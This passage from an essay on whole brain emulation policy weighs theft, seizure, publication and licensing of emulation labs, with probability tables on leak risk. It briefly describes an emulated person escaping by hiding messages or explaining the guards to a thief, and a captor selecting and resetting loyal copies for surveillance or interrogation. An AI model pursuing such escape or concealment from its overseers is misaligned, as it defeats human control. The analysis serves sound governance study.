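The thief would then need a buyer with a large computing cluster. The largest human-scale simulation so far, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), gives an idea of what a buyer with less efficient software could do. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so eight hours of an emulated person's thought would take three to six weeks. It also had only 47.8 trillion synapses, just over a quarter of the sceptics' figure.

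A host state would have none of these difficulties. Its soldiers could unplug the storage cabinet and drive away with it, or stay and run the emulation on the laboratory's own chips. It could order guards to stop searching bags, and could pressure employees whose families live in the country. Measures that stop an insider would barely slow it down. Defences that might work against a state, such as dividing keys among several countries, would do little against an employee already permitted to open the files.

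An emulated person who felt like a prisoner might help a thief in return for a promise of freedom, perhaps by hiding a message or explaining how the guards work. Cutting the person off from outsiders would reduce this risk but make the laboratory more like a prison. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that AI developers have to avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. An emulation laboratory would have to weigh both dangers whenever it tightened security. Regular private conversations with someone the emulated person trusts might reduce the motive to escape, but they would also reduce secrecy somewhat.

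### Whether to publish the software

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that whether secrecy is safer than openness depends on computer security. Open development appears safer if operators can secure the computers that run emulations, but it may be more dangerous if computers are bound to remain insecure.

Openness has advantages when computers are secure, because many groups can look for faults in the software and nobody gains a long lead from a secret method. When computers are insecure, an intruder who has copied an emulation file can download a program to run it, then break into other people's machines to make more copies. So Eckersley and Sandberg also ask whether computer owners can keep control of their processor time. Emulation is comparatively safe if they can, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processor time is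 easy to steal.

Eckersley and Sandberg suspect that computers can be secured well enough, and tentatively recommend open research and free software. They were judging the computer security of 2014, but the size of early emulations gives their view some support. A thief would have to take over about 20,000 chips at once and keep them working in step, which the owner would probably notice. A halt to AI development would make theft harder still, because governments would be monitoring the chips. Both protections would weaken if researchers learned to run emulations on a few hundred chips.

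An emulation laboratory could publish its software without publishing anyone's file. Outside scientists could then find errors by running the software on animal brains. But the laboratory would lose part of its lead over a secret project, which would no longer have to work out the modelling, though it would still need a scanning plant and chips.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. A halt lasting decades could make those effects more sudden. If chips kept improving while the neuroscience lagged, the first emulation might be cheap to copy as soon as it worked. Governments could reduce this danger by slowing chip production as well.

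More tentatively, they suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that the first emulations could be of many different people. This conflicts with waiting for methods to succeed in mice before scanning any human. The laboratory would also have to guard the scans for years before anyone could run them, and a thief who copied them could keep the copies until then.

### Partial results and ordinary AI

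Another argument against openness is that sharing research could be dangerous even if the research stops short of an emulation. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, any project that succeeded in making a true human emulation would have had dangerous capabilities some time earlier. For example, a team might work out how the cortex learns before it understood what makes people feel compassion. AI developers could then build systems that learn the same way but lack compassion. That danger would remain even if the project stalled and never produced the benefits of emulation.

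Shortcuts could add to the danger. If modellers cannot measure how a group of neurons changes, they may train the missing part until the whole model performs well, which might make the model more capable without making it more human. According to 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that brain-inspired AI would be less safe than other kinds.

In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one participant agrees that full emulation projects are net harmful but defends mapping the brain's wiring. The cortex uses similar circuits throughout, so thousands of small studies have already measured most of what a complete map would show about learning. Innate drives such as loneliness depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons outside the cortex. Neuroscientists carefully describe about ten of these groups a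 year, so at that rate the work would take centuries. A map would show which groups to study first, and the findings might help researchers give an AI humane motives.

The author replies that the argument is not mainly about mapping, which would not produce an emulation by itself. But the author distrusts promises that a project will help safety more than it helps AI development, because AI researchers have often made such promises with bad results.

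The sceptics estimate that spending $100 million on emulation before advanced AI exists would make that AI arrive only about a day sooner, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in AI. That is good evidence about early research, when nobody can copy much from a brain, but weaker evidence about a nearly finished project, when the argument from partial results applies most strongly.

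A halt would only partly remove this danger. Unlike an emulation file, a learning method might be short enough for a scientist to memorise and take to a secret project. The laboratory could publish wiring maps and security tools while holding back detailed rules for how human cortex learns. Someone would have to decide which findings to keep secret, and outside scientists would have trouble checking work that depended on the secret rules.

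### What a captor could do with an emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how a government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal emulation. The government would start with an emulated person it trusted. It could put copies through staged situations, watch their software directly and keep the version that proved most loyal. After a short period of work, it would replace each copy of that version with a fresh one from the same saved state, so that none had time to change its mind.

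A dictator today depends on thousands of people who might refuse an order. In Shulman's scenario, one loyal copy could be assigned to watch each of the other residents. He notes that a government could use this power to protect a liberal constitution or to create a permanent tyranny.

The scheme needs copies that accept deletion. Shulman thinks some people would, either because they cared more about a shared cause than their own survival or because they regarded another copy as a continuation of themselves. He cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if their body is destroyed and an exact copy is built elsewhere. But a laboratory's founders would be very unlikely to choose people for their loyalty to a future captor. The captor could try to change an emulation's loyalties by altering its software, though Shulman expects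 most such experiments to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill.

A captor might do better to seize the scanning plant and scan a loyal volunteer. Even with all the microscopes the sceptics assume, this would take about a year, giving other countries some time to respond. The risk of seizure is a reason to guard the plant as well as the files, and perhaps to put them in different countries.

Shulman assumes that emulations are cheap, but early ones would not be. The table uses the sceptics' central figures of 20,000 chips and $40,000 an hour. Their estimates range from half to twice those figures.

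| Copies running all year | Chips | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | $350 million |
| 10 | 200,000 | $3.5 billion |
| 100 | 2 million | $35 billion |
| 1,000 | 20 million | $350 billion |

A thousand copies, roughly the strength of an army battalion, would need almost all the frontier AI chips now in the world. A captor also couldn't make up for having few copies by running them much faster. An emulation running at ten times human speed would have to complete each step in ten microseconds. The sceptics estimate that the arithmetic for the neurons alone takes about eleven microseconds, so they expect no more than about five times human speed.

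A few copies could still be valuable for what they know, for example if the emulated person had once worked on codes or weapons. An interrogator could try one lie, restore the saved version and try another, and the emulation would not remember the earlier attempts. A thousand hours of questioning would cost between $8 million and $40 million, which an intelligence agency could afford. The founders could reduce this danger by refusing to scan anyone who knew important secrets, including the laboratory's security staff.

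A thief could also store a stolen file until it became cheaper to run. If the cost of running an emulation halved every three years, an hour that cost $40,000 at the time of the theft would cost about $300 after 21 years. The low power of early emulations gives governments time to prepare, but a file stolen early could still be used to cause harm later.

Inspectors at emulation laboratories could use Shulman's methods too. He suggests that two countries that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams of emulated monitors, each side supplying a copy it trusted. The monitors could examine secret sites, send out only short public messages and then return to an earlier saved state, so that they took no secrets home. Emulated inspectors could therefore see everything in a laboratory without leaking it. They would have to agree to having their memories repeatedly erased, and running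 two of them would take about 40,000 chips.

### Leaks from one laboratory and from ten

Nobody knows how often an emulation laboratory would leak. The probabilities below are invented, to show how the number of laboratories affects the result.

Suppose each laboratory has a 1% chance of a leak in any year, regardless of what happens at the others. The chance that a single laboratory goes 20 years without a leak is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. With ten laboratories, the chance that none of them leaks in 20 years is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 87%.

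If each of ten licensed laboratories independently has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. A single laboratory with the same 1% risk would be safer, but it might attract more attacks. If its yearly risk rose to 9.6%, it would lose that advantage.

| Licensed laboratories | Chance of at least one leak in 20 years | Yearly risk at which one laboratory is no better |
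|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 63% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 87% | 9.6% |

A single laboratory could face the same risk of theft as ten laboratories combined. Suppose ten spy agencies each attack a different laboratory, and each has an independent 1% chance of success a year. The chance of at least one theft is 9.6% a year, and it is the same if all ten agencies attack a single laboratory with the same chance of success. Concentrating the work would reduce the risk only if the single laboratory were better guarded than each of the ten, or if some of the agencies gave up. The single laboratory might well be better guarded, since it could spend ten security budgets on one building.

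These figures treat any leak as equally bad. That is reasonable for a method, because once one laboratory has leaked it, thieves don't need to steal it from the others. But when the files of emulated people leak, the harm depends on how many people are exposed. Suppose there are 100 such people and a leak exposes everyone at that laboratory. If one laboratory holds all 100, there is an 18% chance of losing all of them, or an average loss of 18 people. If ten laboratories hold ten people each, every laboratory has an 18% chance of losing its ten, so the average loss is still 18.

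A single laboratory protects the emulated people no better than ten licensed ones at a yearly risk of 1%, and worse if its risk is higher. But it protects the methods better than all ten together, even if it is up to nine times as likely to leak as each of them.

### When a state seizes one of ten

When a laboratory is seized, it matters a great deal whether anyone else still has one. Suppose the chance of seizure is also 1% a year for each laboratory. With one laboratory, there is an 18% chance that a single captor will control all lawful emulation within 20 years. With ten laboratories in ten countries, there is an 87% chance that at least one will be seized in that time, but the chance that all ten will be seized is about one in 25 million.

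If one of ten licensed laboratories were captured, the other nine would limit what the captor could do. Their scientists would know what emulations were capable of and might recognise the work of emulations in a new weapon or a break-in. Their governments could use emulations for defence, and staff who fled the captured laboratory would have somewhere to go. If there were only one laboratory, its captor would have no such rivals until another country built its own, which could take years.

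On these figures, captors would seize an average of 18 out of 100 emulated people under either arrangement. Licensing protects everyone else from a monopoly, but the existence of rival laboratories would not free the people in the captured one.

All these results assume that the laboratories fail independently, which they probably would not. Suppose half of each laboratory's 1% risk comes from something they share, so that when it fails, all ten fail together. The following figures apply to both leaks and seizures.

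| Over 20 years | One laboratory | Ten independent laboratories | Ten with half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 18% | 87% | 67% |
| All fail | 18% | 1 in 25 million | about 10% |

The first row matters most for leaks of methods, and sharing makes ten laboratories look somewhat better there. With sharing, a single laboratory would lose its advantage at a yearly risk of 5.4% instead of 9.6%. But sharing also removes much of the protection that ten laboratories offered against seizure, for which the second row matters most.

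The ten laboratories are more likely to share software than anything else. If they all used the same program to store their files, one flaw in it could expose every emulated person at once. Staff would also move between laboratories in such a small field, and one spy might work at three of them over a career.

A shared sponsor would matter most for seizure. If one country paid for most of the laboratories or supplied all their chips, its government might gain control of them without sending soldiers, by threatening to withhold money or spare parts until their directors cooperated. Ten laboratories in ten countries could then give little more protection than one. A treaty could limit how many laboratories any one government may fund and require each laboratory to keep a stock of spare chips.

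Separating the software would be harder, because inspectors would prefer to learn one system instead of ten. The laboratories could share tests for emulations and a format for reporting to inspectors, but use different programs to lock and store files. Each would then need its own security engineers, and the smaller laboratories might struggle to find good ones.
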